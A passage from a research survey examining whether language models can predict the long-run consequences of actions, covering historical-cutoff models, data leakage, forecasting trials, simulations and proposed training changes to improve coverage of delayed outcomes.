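Llama is more useful as a check on the descriptions themselves. Its surprise stays flat across the decades and falls slightly for recent ones, so descriptions of later events are not harder to predict for a model trained on text about the period. But including the year in the score puts the old models at a disadvantage, because a model trained only on text up to 1913 will assign "1964" a low probability whatever happened that year.

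### How little of the surprise is foresight

The surprise of a text t that describes an event e splits roughly into two parts:

surprise(t) = −log₂ P(e) − log₂ P(t | e)

The first part depends on the probability the model assigned to the event, and the second on the names, vocabulary and style the writer used to describe it. A person in 1930 who correctly predicted a Moon landing still could not have predicted the name Neil Armstrong.

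In a description 100 bytes long, or about 100 letters, the event itself adds 1 bit to the total for a model that gave it a 50% chance and 6.6 bits for a model that gave it a 1% chance. Those are very different forecasts, but they change the score by only 0.056 bits per byte. Talkie's average rose by 0.47 bits per byte, more than eight times as much. Some of that rise may come from events far less likely than 1%, as specific events usually are, but even an excellent forecaster would score little better on those.

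Vocabulary could explain much of the rest. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) tested Polish models trained on text from 1800 to 1918 by putting newer and older words into matched sentences. In the largest model, with 349 million parameters, the newer words scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher than the older ones. Two modern Polish models did not show this gap. If one ten-letter word in the 100-letter description scored 3.1 bits per byte higher, the score for the whole description would rise by 0.31 bits per byte, two thirds of Talkie's increase. The comparison is rough because Talkie is far larger and was trained on English.

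Writing style can affect a model's accuracy even when the content is timeless. Luo and colleagues took a standard test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and kept the scenes that needed no knowledge of life after 1800. They then had Claude rewrite these in old-fashioned prose, changing "baking cookies", for example, to "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Talkie's accuracy barely changed.

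The most careful of these studies is in Chinese. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) trained a model with just under a billion parameters on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. It then divided the model's prediction error on historical annals, which scholars compiled after the cutoff, by a modern model's error on the same passages. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The same calculation gave about 1.00 for four modern models.

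The rise began before 1840 and continued gradually. Liu attributes it to the fact that the court chronicles that make up most of the model's material on the period end in 1820. To test the effect of coverage, Liu trained smaller models on different collections. Adding later court records lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' scores diverged starting in the 1820s, when the added records begin. The model trained with the added records predicted the annals better because its training data included more of their sources. Coverage may matter less in Talkie's test, since a newspaper's list of events depends less directly on particular sources. Still, Liu's result is a good reason not to treat such curves as measures of foresight.

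Luo and colleagues also found that the models' surprise started to rise shortly before the cutoff, much as Claude's errors on economic statistics did. A lack of retrospective text could explain this, but the test can't distinguish missing text about outcomes from fewer mentions of the event itself.

### Later text in old collections

Keeping later text out of the training data has proved difficult. An early version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed several New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues filtered the text with software that looks for anachronistic phrases, but they acknowledge that the released model still has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

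Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to publications that appear over many years. Library records may date every volume in a series by the year the series began. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that describes the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 got into the training data because the series began in 1882. A passage about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 seems to have come from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The passage credits Martin Luther King's movement with bringing about the Act. Passages like this are the most important ones to exclude from a test of consequences, because they link an outcome to its cause.

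Models rarely seem able to recite facts leaked from later texts. Luo and colleagues asked models about 1,744 well-known events and counted the answers that gave correct information beyond what was in the question. The chat version of Talkie did so for 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. But a model may have learned enough from a later text to favour the right answer, even if it can't recall the text. Surprise curves may not reveal these leaks either. Liu searched the Chinese collection for signs of later material and found at least four whole books from after 1840, along with later prefaces and notes, none of which had shown up in the tests of the model.

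### Comparing Talkie with its web-trained twin

Old collections contain more books and fewer immediate reactions than the web. Library books make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text. Because a book usually takes longer to write than a post, these collections may include a larger share of delayed outcomes, though no known study has measured this. Comparing Talkie with its twin would be useful if it could show whether that larger share helps models.

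Talkie and its twin differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. All of Talkie's text comes from scans of printed pages, and Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The two models' training texts also cover different subjects, since nobody in 1930 wrote about software. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, and removing questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered roughly halved the gap.

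The twin also has an unfair advantage on events after 1930, because its training data covers them. Collections of old text are selective too. Göttlich and colleagues describe a workshop contribution arguing that historical models reflect which documents survived and which were later digitised. For example, the prospectus of a successful railway may have been more likely to reach a library than that of a failed one.

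### Other models, and tests that ask for answers

Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in summer 2026, and estimated they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. But in September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* still described Talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

Having several cutoffs may matter more than model size for studying how predictions change with distance from the cutoff. The Ranke-4B models, from a team led from the University of Zurich, have 4 billion parameters each and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Sarkar's *StoriesLM v2 1950* is one of 125 much smaller models trained on a growing sequence of historical text. Researchers can ask models in such a family the same question about a 1950 outcome, so the difficulty of the event itself cancels out when they compare results across cutoffs. Unfamiliar vocabulary would still be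 a bigger problem for the models with earlier cutoffs.

No one seems to have published a test that scores forecasts from one of these models. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* covers Talkie's descriptions of the world in 2026, but these are anecdotes.

The closest precedent is *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Nearly all the correct answers come from texts of the time, and each question has three to seven wrong answers. For models whose probabilities are available, *Chronologic* compares the probability of the right answer with those of the wrong ones, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

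Talkie had the best overall Brier score, 0.157, against 0.163 for its web-trained twin. On questions with a missing sentence or phrase, it gave the right answer the highest probability 40% of the time, and the twin did so 18% of the time. Some of this advantage probably comes from style. A modern model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, scored 9% on these questions, which is worse than guessing, so it must often have given higher probabilities to wrong answers that sounded modern. Fine-tuning raised its score to 36%, but its accuracy on questions of knowledge and inference went from 37% to 34%. So the method works for comparing answers only if they all sound as though they come from the same period.

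### A better test of long-run consequences

A better test would describe an action in the language of its time, name a delay, and ask the model to choose among outcomes that differ only in what happened. Suppose researchers find 400 American toll bridges that opened in 1929 or 1930 and use official registers to look up the status of each after one, ten and thirty years. They then give the model a description of the bridge from a local newspaper of the time, followed by "Thirty years after it opened, the bridge" and one of three endings: "still charges a toll", "is free to cross" or "stands closed to traffic".

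The researchers would turn the model's probabilities for the three endings into a forecast:

forecast(a) = P(a | bridge, delay) ÷ Σ P(a′ | bridge, delay)

The sum runs over all three endings. None of them contains a name or word that was new after 1930, which removes most of what contaminates the surprise tests. The model might still favour one ending because the phrase is common. To correct for this, researchers could adapt Duderstadt and Helm's correction and divide each ending's probability by its probability when the prompt mentions no particular bridge. They should also report the uncorrected scores, because the correction removes real knowledge of how often bridges close.

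Random guessing is too weak a baseline. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models about past American economic growth, giving them only a date. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models whose training data could not have included the answers still scored up to 0.64, because they had learned general patterns about dates and eras. For the bridges, a fair baseline is a table of what had happened to bridges from the 1880s and 1890s after the same intervals, which a careful person could have compiled in 1930.

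If the hypothesis is right, Talkie will fall further behind this table as the delay grows, and its thirty-year errors will lean towards what was true after one year. In this example, it would overestimate how many bridges still charge tolls. The researchers could also repeat the questions without naming a delay, to test the model's default horizon. With 400 bridges, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of ten points between one year and thirty would be clear. To show that a lack of retrospective text caused the drop, the researchers would need a separate experiment that removes such text from training.

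Asking the same questions about bridges from the 1880s would test whether Talkie can do the task at all, since its training text may record what became of them. Talkie is weak by current standards. It scored 50% on the original wording of the everyday-scenes test, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. If it failed on both the older and the newer bridges, that would be weak evidence that it lacks foresight.

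Major historical events also complicate the test. With a 1930 cutoff, every ten-year outcome comes after the Depression, and every thirty-year outcome comes after both the Depression and the Second World War. A model that judges bridges sensibly could still fail to predict the war's effects on them. Repeating the test with other cutoffs would help, since the thirty years after 1875, for example, include neither event. So far, though, the models with the earliest cutoffs are among the weakest.

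Using obscure bridges would reduce the risk from leaks. Researchers could go further by borrowing a method from *SocietyBench* (2026), a forecasting test that replaces every name and shifts every date so that a model cannot recognise the event. This would also make the test fairer for Talkie's web-trained twin, although its training text would still include the facts that Americans bought far more cars after the war and that governments built free highways for them.

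## Predicting and weighing the effects of an action years later

Predicting how things will stand in five years is different from predicting what an action will have changed by then. Suppose that five years after people join a diet programme, 20% of them are slimmer than when they started. If 15% of similar people who never joined are slimmer too, the programme's effect is only 5 percentage points. In symbols, the effect of action A on outcome o at delay d is

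effect(A, d) = P(o | A, d) − P(o | no A, d)

A model that correctly predicts a 20% success rate will still mislead someone deciding whether to join the programme if it attributes all of that success to the programme.

Missing an effect of this size hardly changes a forecaster's Brier score. Someone who ignores the programme and says 15% instead of 20% scores worse by 0.05², or 0.0025, on average. On ForecastBench's dataset questions in 2024, the gap between the best model and the superforecasters was eight times as large.

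Randomised trials supply the missing comparison, because the group that doesn't receive the intervention shows what would have happened without it. Researchers can measure the long-run effect by comparing the two groups years later, but they seldom do.

### People forecasting the results of trials

The economist David Rhys Bernard found a way to test long-range forecasts of effects without a long wait. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal on Manifund, describes the method. Bernard chose seven trials that had released only early results, typically from about two years after the start, and would soon release results from years five to ten. Forecasting a ten-year result from a two-year one is in effect an eight-year forecast, but Bernard could score it as soon as the new results arrived.

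In the finished study, Bernard and Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects from 511 people. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than members of the public, and the forecasters beat the academics on the main measure of accuracy. But neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Giving randomly chosen participants advice on forecasting, or details of the programme or the place, did not detectably improve their forecasts.

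According to Bernard's Manifund summary of an earlier draft, the forecasters were better than academics at giving a range of likely effects, but no better at naming the single most likely one. All the groups were overconfident.

The study shows that long-run effects are hard to predict even for people with relevant expertise. It didn't test models, so it can't show how they compare with people. The same design would suit models well, because holding back the long-run results keeps them out of the training data. A new test would need other trials with unpublished follow-ups, since current models may have been trained on text about these seven.

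People also tend to expect too much of interventions. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 100 projects that researchers posted on a prediction platform from 2020 to 2024, 66 of which have results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, although the average forecast was a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. More confident forecasters were less accurate. A model that overestimates effects may therefore only be making an error that is common among people.

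Statistical forecasts offer another baseline. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed eight trials in poorer countries, with forecasts reaching 1 to 20 years ahead. The method first uses data from outside the trial to estimate how people's early outcomes relate to their later ones. It then predicts later outcomes for both groups in the trial from their early outcomes, and takes the difference.

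The analysis compares forecasts of the same result made at different distances in time, such as predictions of deworming's ten-year effect on income from two years of data and from six. Using the same result prevents long-range forecasting from looking easy just because the long-range questions were easier. The uncorrected predictions tended to be too low, so extrapolating from early outcomes does not always overstate an intervention's effect. After a correction for average bias, the remaining error grew gradually and roughly linearly with distance, though eight trials are too few to rule out other shapes. If a language model's errors on the same trials grew much faster, distance alone would not explain them well.

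### Models predicting the results of experiments

Some studies have asked models to predict effects directly. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on 1,261 conclusions from 276 experiments in leading economics journals. The models were given a description of each experiment and three possible conclusions: the real one, its reverse, and, typically, that there was no relationship. For instance, housing vouchers might reduce employment, increase it, or have no effect on it. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when the prompt had it first consider what would decide the answer.

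Random guessing would score 33%, but that baseline may be too low. If few of the published conclusions were findings of no effect, a model could ignore that option and get about half right by guessing between the other two, which is still well below the 78%.

GPT-4o may have memorized some of the results. Chen and colleagues argue against this, noting that accuracy was highest on papers published in 2024, after the model's training text ended. But economists often circulate drafts for years before publication, so the model could have been trained on many of these results.

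The errors were also consistent. Across 20 repeats of the same question, the method was almost always right on 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong on 18%. Averaging repeated answers would therefore do little to correct the errors.

The score counts only the direction of an effect, so a model that expects a small benefit gets the same score as one that expects an enormous benefit. Chen and colleagues also don't separate short follow-ups from long ones. Their prompts state how long each experiment lasted, so sorting the answers by duration would be an easy first check of whether accuracy falls with time. The check would be rough, because researchers may measure outcomes long after an experiment ends.

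*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict the size of effects. The study used two real trials of ways to raise Covid-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana, with vaccination confirmed from official records. Each model used a participant's profile and the treatment they received to estimate their probability of vaccination. Averaging these probabilities within each group gives predicted vaccination rates, and comparing the groups gives predicted effects.

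The team tested four open models as released and after fine-tuning on related vaccination studies, on a pilot sample from the trial itself, or on both in turn. The pilot sample was a fifth of the trial, and the team tested the predictions on another three fifths that the models had not seen. The table shows the Swedish results for the open models. One of the five treatments was a payment of 200 kronor. The typical error is the root-mean-square error across all five effects.

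| Source of the forecast | Effect of the payment (points) | Typical error (points) | Group rates within sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 4.7 | – | – |
| Models as released | 0.2 to 8.4 | 2.3 to 24.7 | 0% |
| Models tuned on related studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | 8.0 to 19.1 | 0% |
| Models tuned on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 83% |
| The pilot's own results, no model | 2.6 | 1.7 | 83% |
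| Assuming no effect | 0 | 2.3 | – |

The models tuned on the pilot reproduced its results, including its chance errors. Their predicted vaccination rates looked very accurate, but the pilot's own rates were just as accurate, and assuming that no treatment worked predicted the effects at least as well as the tuned models did.

In Ghana, models tuned only on the pilot made their predictions partly by learning the names of the pilot villages. A person's village accounted for at least 96% of the variation in these predictions. In villages the models had not seen, a small cash payment raised vaccination by 13.3 points, but the models predicted increases of between 1.8 and 6.6 points.

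The tuned models may still have learned something about effects. Sampling noise in the Swedish trial could by itself produce a typical error of up to 3.5 points, so even a model that predicted the true effects exactly might have scored no better. The evidence against the untuned models and those tuned on related studies is stronger, because many of their errors were far larger than noise could explain.

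A document's presence in the training text doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, at least for open models with up to 32 billion parameters. This bears on the objection that a single good retrospective source can outweigh many early reports. The Swedish trial appears in the training text of OLMo 2, one of the open models, but OLMo 2 did not reproduce its results. GPT-4o, without tuning, put the payment's effect at 4.2 points, which matches the published estimate, but Batistoni and colleagues can't rule out that it had memorized the answer.

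The models in these two studies are old or fairly small by the standards of late 2026. Getting vaccinated is also an early outcome, so to test the hypothesis, researchers would have to ask about a later one, such as the participants' health five years later.

### Slow causes as people imagine them

Most actions have never been tested in a trial, but one dataset covers a broad range of these at long delays. For *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers write 8,080 pairs of causes and effects. The workers had to place each effect months, years, decades or centuries after its cause, and they also wrote facts that would strengthen or weaken the link. In one example from the instructions, a football team receives a lot of funding and wins the league years later. The link is stronger if the team can hire excellent coaches and players, and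 weaker if corruption wastes the money.

The dataset, δ-CAUSAL, has 11,245 entries, because some pairs have more than one set of added facts. About 48% of the entries have a delay of months, 40% years, 10% decades and 1% centuries. So even when workers had to think of delayed effects, they chose the shortest permitted delay almost half the time. They chose it for 64% of the entries about travel and 35% of those about the environment.

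Cui and colleagues use the dataset for two tests. The first test checks whether a numerical measure of causal strength rises when they add a strengthening fact and falls when they add a weakening one. Two existing measures failed, one by treating nearly every added fact as strengthening and the other by treating most as weakening. The second test checks whether a model can write such facts. Experts judged 84% of GPT-3.5's weakening facts valid, compared with 94.5% of those written by people. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and Cui and colleagues do not compare its performance at different delays.

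A more basic limitation is that the effects come from people's beliefs about what would happen. Three other workers checked each pair, but nobody compared the pairs with real outcomes. The football funding example counts as a valid cause and effect even though most well-funded teams don't win their league. Another example in the instructions gives the claim that nicotine "has been shown to soothe the heart" as a reason to doubt that smoking leads to heart disease. A model with the same misconceptions as the crowd would do well on this dataset, so we can't use it to tell whether early reports have misled both.

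### Simulated lifetimes

Another approach is to have a language model simulate the years that nobody has observed. *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (Ming, 2025) simulated 2,500 fictional people up to age 65. Each person had four copies. Two received training in psychological resilience, one at age 6 and the other at age 18, and the other two received a sham version at those ages.

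In each simulated year, a program drew an event, such as a layoff or an illness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote how the person responded, and a smaller model converted the response into changes in wealth, health and education. Training at age 6 reduced the share of people who died before 65 from 20.2% to 11.1% and raised wealth by 43%. Training at 18 reduced it from 20.1% to 15.3% and raised wealth by 20%. Ming estimates that training one year's American first-graders would add about $301 billion to their wealth by retirement age.

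These figures mostly reflect what went into the simulation. Ming set the odds of events using effect sizes from a collection of 3,917 research articles, including how mortality varies with resilience. Gemini also received relevant findings before writing each response, for example that highly resilient people are 20% less likely to develop symptoms of depression after losing a job. To validate the simulation, Ming showed that its link between resilience and mortality agrees with a published meta-analysis, but this is weak evidence because Ming had used similar findings to set the odds.

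In any case, the check was very hard to fail. In the simulation, each additional standard deviation of resilience was associated with 24% more wealth, while the figure often cited in the literature is about 10% more lifetime earnings. Ming attributes the difference to gains that compound over a career and considers the result plausible.

The simulation also assumes that the training's benefit lasts, which is the most important thing to establish about a long-run effect. The training is a set of instructions that stays in the prompt for the rest of the simulated person's life, but a real child may forget a year-long course by the age of ten. Much of the literature on resilience is also correlational. If resilience and good health each contribute to the other, training would help less than the correlations suggest.

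Ming presents the method as a source of hypotheses and warns that its precision is misleading. Comparing identical copies gives very narrow margins of error, but these cover only the randomness inside the simulation. If the published literature favours successes, the simulation will repeat that bias over fifty simulated years, and running more copies will only make the biased answer look more certain. A fairer test would simulate a real trial whose long-run results appear in neither the model's training data nor the article collection.

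### Valuing late effects and predicting them

A decision also depends on how much weight late effects get. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four models vote on American policies on behalf of 100 fictional voters. In one version, a model rated how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no", from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year steps covering 30 years. The researchers then added up the ratings:

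U = Σ αᵗ uₜ, for t = 0 to 5

Here uₜ is the rating for step t, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later steps. With α at 1, every step counts equally. With α at 0.5, the first five years get 51% of the total weight and the last five get less than 2%. The vote goes to the option with the higher total.

A hypothetical policy shows how the weights and the forecasts interact. A "yes" leaves the voter 20 points worse off than a "no" in the first five years, but its true effect is to leave the voter 5 points better off in each of the five later steps.

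| Weight α | Predicted gain in each later step | Total for "yes" minus "no" | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (correct) | +5 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 (too low) | −5 | No |
| 0.5 | 5 (correct) | −15.2 | No |

The model in the second row gives the last five years as much weight as the first, but it underestimates the late gains and so votes "no", which is wrong by its own standard. The model in the third row predicts those gains perfectly but votes "no" because it gives them little weight. Since the votes are identical, an observer would have to see the predictions to tell what went wrong. More retrospective text might help the second-row model, but it wouldn't help the third-row model unless it also changed how much weight that model gives to late gains.

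Fulay and colleagues found that giving more weight to the long term moved the models' votes towards their default positions, the ones they took when they were not representing anyone. On contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its default position for 63% of voters when it predicted how each person would vote, and for 83% when the long-term ratings counted heavily. Averaged over the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

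On issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, the same change moved votes towards the experts. The models may have learned the long-run effects of those policies, or they may just have been returning to their defaults, which already matched the experts' position on every one of these issues. Nobody checked the 30-year ratings against actual outcomes. With little evidence about the distant future, a model might base its answer on its general stance towards the policy.

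Uncertainty is another reason to give late effects less weight, even for someone who is perfectly patient. Rethink Priorities uses a model by the economist Duncan Webb in which a sceptical reader starts out expecting no effect, then sees a forecast. The reader multiplies the forecast by

w(t) = s² ÷ (s² + n(t)²)

where s is the spread of effects the reader considered plausible beforehand, and n(t) is the forecast's typical error at distance t. When the two are equal, the forecast counts for half. The post extrapolates from its trials to find when the weight would fall to 10%, but its summary says 561 years and its introduction says 1,600, so the figure is best ignored.

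This formula assumes that forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. Forecasts drawn from text that favours successes will be too high on average, and many similar reports will make n(t) look small. The reader would then trust the biased forecast more than a noisy but unbiased one.

### A preference about time inside a model

Experiments on time discounting don't test prediction, because they specify both the reward and when it will arrive. The low discount rates that Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured therefore show only how models weigh stated sums.

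The same researchers looked for the preference inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model that processes text in a series of layers. They used several methods, including swapping internal activity between prompts to see which parts changed the model's choice. Four methods pointed to the middle and later layers, from 17 to 35. In these layers, they found that time horizons form clusters ordered from seconds to centuries. The model turns this graded information into a choice between the short-term and long-term options at the point where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins.

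Adding a suitable pattern of activity at layer 22 also shifted the model's preference, raising the odds that it favoured a long-term completion over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse.

This technique could test whether valuing the future and predicting it are separate inside a model. Researchers could make the model favour the long term, then ask it what share of dieters will be slimmer after five years. If its preference changed but its prediction didn't, valuing and predicting would be at least partly separate. If the model also became more optimistic about later outcomes, training that makes models more patient could distort their forecasts.

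Another experiment shows that a model can represent a time horizon well and still fail to use it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and gave a deadline by which the choice had to pay off. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could meet it, but Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

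A small model asked about effects five years away may not give an answer that covers that time span. This is much less of a concern for the leading models when the deadline is explicit and the task is simple.

### Measuring the default horizon

To find a model's default horizon, researchers can ask about the same action with and without specifying a delay. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of a programme's participants will be slimmer after three months, 60% after one year and 20% after five years. Asked in a separate conversation with no delay specified, it predicts 70%, halfway between its answers for three months and one year. If its answers change evenly with the logarithm of time between those two points, its default horizon for this question is about six months.

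The method only works for actions whose effects change over time. If a model expects the same result at every delay, we can't tell from its answer to a question with no stated delay which delay it assumes by default.

The 70% could also be a blend, since weighting the model's three-month answer at 83% and its five-year answer at 17% gives 70%. Researchers could distinguish a blend from a default horizon of six months by including actions whose effects rise and then fall. If a model predicts a 50% success rate at three months, 90% at six months and 50% at five years, the six-month default gives 90%, while the blend gives 50%.

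Mentioning a delay may also act as a hint. Someone who asks "Will they still be slimmer after five years?" seems to expect bad news. Neutral wording would help, as would a wide range of delays, including very short ones. Another check is to add a detail unrelated to time, such as the town where the programme runs, and see how much the answer changes.

With trial results to compare against, researchers can split the error a user would experience. Let m(A) be the model's answer without a delay, m(A, 5) its answer for five years, and P(5) the true five-year rate. Then

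m(A) − P(5) = [m(A) − m(A, 5)] + [m(A, 5) − P(5)]

The first bracket is the error from the default horizon, and the second is the error that remains after the user names the delay. In the diet example with even coverage, a model that copies the text gives an estimate 58 points too high when the user names no delay, all from the default. When writers favour five-year successes, the estimate is about 60 points too high, with 8 points from the default and 51 that remain after the user names the delay (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). The same split works for effects if researchers also ask what would have happened without the programme.

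If the first bracket has a standard deviation of about 20 points across actions, averaging it over 100 actions would give a standard error of about 2 points. Researchers could measure it for any current model in an afternoon, because it requires only the model's own answers. The second bracket requires trials with measurements at two delays, and it may be hard to find enough of them.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that when prompts have no deadline, Qwen3-4B has a stable preference that doesn't depend on the order of the options. This comes close to measuring which delay the model assumes when a question leaves time out. But the prompts state when each sum arrives, so the experiment only measures which delay the model prefers.

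Most people ask a model what will happen if they quit their job or if their city bans cars, rather than asking for percentages, and get a few paragraphs in reply. Researchers could have the model list the consequences, then label each one by how long it would take to appear. Repeating the question with "over the next thirty years" added would show how many late consequences the model could list but had left out. Post-training may shape these lists as much as pretraining does, because people usually rate such answers before anyone can know the outcome.

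Assuming a short delay is appropriate for some questions. Researchers could therefore also collect real questions that don't mention a delay, ask the people who wrote them how far ahead they were thinking, and compare their answers with the delay the model assumed.

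## Changing the training data or the training signal

Training text can cover late outcomes poorly in four ways, and each needs a different fix. Too few people write about these outcomes, writers don't connect them to the actions that caused them, writers favour some results over others, or the text doesn't make clear how long after the action it is describing.

The table extends the diet example to two possible repairs. It gives the success rate a model would report if it copied the share of successes in its training text. The true rate after five years is 20%. The first repair repeats every five-year text 25 times. The second adds one short record for each of the 1,000 programmes, stating its result after five years.

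| Training text | Even coverage, no delay named | Even coverage, five years | Successes favoured, no delay named | Successes favoured, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 20% | 80% | 71% |
| Five-year texts repeated 25 times | 50% | 20% | 75% | 71% |
| A record of every programme added | 40% | 20% | 41% | 21% |

### Giving retrospective text more weight

Developers would first have to find the passages that describe what came of an action, perhaps with a small classifier, and then sample them more often. Selecting passages by publication date would work poorly, because a newspaper report from 1962 covers as short a span of time as one from today. The total amount of training can stay the same, so the main drawback is that the model would train on less of the other text.

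Repeating long-horizon texts in the training data changes how a model answers a question that names no delay, but it adds no new evidence. An estimate based on 20 texts still has a standard error of 9 percentage points after each text is copied 25 times, and the model may only memorise the wording. If writers favour successes, the copies have the same bias. Digitising follow-up studies that no model has been trained on would help more.

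No known pretraining experiment has weighted text by how long the outcomes it describes took to appear. The nearest results concern the age of documents. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes models trained on documents in strict date order. These models adapt to new trends but get worse on historical precedents, and mixing varied older examples into each batch counters this decline. The work doesn't show whether the older examples also change what a model expects to follow from a new action.

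### Joining actions to their later outcomes

Sometimes the outcome is on record but nobody has linked it to the action. Developers could create the missing document by taking an early report on a programme, searching for later records of the same programme, and having a language model write a passage that gives both, with dates. There is some reason to think that text written for this purpose can work. Feng and colleagues changed a model's causal beliefs by inserting invented statements into ordinary documents, and Kamath and colleagues found that captions deliberately written to include otherwise missing information helped the image models they studied.

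A passage saying that somebody joined a programme in 2021 and weighed less in 2026 can suggest that the programme caused the weight loss. Joshi and colleagues found that models make this mistake from the order of events alone. The passage should therefore include a comparison, for instance that 20% of members weighed less after five years, compared with 15% of similar people who never joined. The model that writes the passage also needs a source for every outcome, or it may fill gaps with what it already expects. Matching actions to outcomes is easiest when the action has a name or a registration number, and much of what people ask about has neither.

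### Recording failures and null results

Of the two repairs in the table, only the added records correct selective reporting, because they cover every programme, whatever its result. Even records for a random 100 of the 1,000 programmes would lower the five-year answer from 71% to 31%, but records for 100 programmes that volunteered their results might not lower it at all.

Medical registers often list a trial before anyone knows its result, so a developer could at least add a record when a trial finished but its results were never published. For most other actions, someone would have to trace the outcomes, which is expensive and often impossible for old programmes.

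No one seems to have tested pretraining on such records. Adding many examples of failure could just make a model pessimistic about everything, much as fine-tuning against the post hoc fallacy replaced one default answer with another. A fair test would check whether the model got better at distinguishing programmes that last from those that don't.

### Dating the text

Labels could help with the default horizon. Without them, according to the same survey, language models tend to average conflicting facts, for example by merging several presidencies into one. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) is an early attempt to fix this. Its method, as described in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), gives the model a timestamp while it learns to fill in hidden words.

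A label helps only if the model learns to use it, and that depends on how developers arrange the text. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on records of invented people from 2000 to 2024. Birthdays stayed fixed, but employers and cities changed. They varied whether each record began with its year and whether the records were in date order or shuffled.

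With shuffled, dated records, a model could say where a person worked in 2005 or in 2020. With the same dated records in date order, it did well only on the years it had just seen and quickly forgot the rest. Zhao and Zhu explain this by how much the year helps with prediction:

benefit of the year = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with it

When a stretch of training text is in date order, a model gains almost nothing from using the year, because a person's employer in March is usually the same in April. Shuffling the text puts a person's different employers close together, so the model needs the year to predict the right one.

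The same calculation for the diet example shows why labels and weighting should be used together. With 500 texts at three months and 20 at five years, knowing the delay saves a model only 0.04 bits per report of success or failure. With 500 texts at each delay, it saves 0.28 bits, over six times as much. When late reports are rare, training only weakly rewards the model for using the delay, even if every document is labeled perfectly.

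However, models trained on text in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact in the same study. Zhao and Zhu propose arranging the text to try to combine quick updates with stable historical knowledge. Their facts are far simpler than consequences, and their models are tiny.

A year alone may also be too coarse a label. *Beyond URLs* (2025) tested adding various kinds of information to the start of pretraining documents. Detailed labels let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained normally on 100 billion, while coarse labels didn't noticeably change how fast the model learned. That comparison measured general performance, so it doesn't show whether a model would use a coarse date when a question requires one.

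Getting the dates is harder than adding them to the training text. *TiMoE* (2025) split its training text into periods, trained a small model on each, and ignored any model whose text was newer than the year in the question. This produced roughly 15% fewer answers that were wrong for the year in question. But it dated documents by when they were collected, which can be years after they were written. Even a correct writing date isn't enough to work out the delay between an action and its outcome, which also requires the date of the action. A useful label would read "result five years after the programme began".

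The easiest fix is to leave the training alone and have the model answer for several delays whenever the user doesn't specify one, which adds a few sentences to the answer. This would solve the problem in the diet example with even coverage, but where writers favour successes, the user would still get 71% for five years.

### Rewarding forecasts after the event

Another approach is to reward a model for being right about what happened. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used this method at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells such training data. They froze a collection of news at a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The model in training saw only news from before that date, reasoned about the question and gave a probability p. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the later news and determined the outcome y, which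 is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reward was the log score:

reward = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Suppose that a diet programme has a 20% chance of lasting success. A forecast of 78% scores −1.26 on average, using natural logarithms, and a forecast of 20% scores −0.50. No forecast has a higher average score than the true chance. The model made four forecasts for each question, and training made those that scored above the average of the four more likely.

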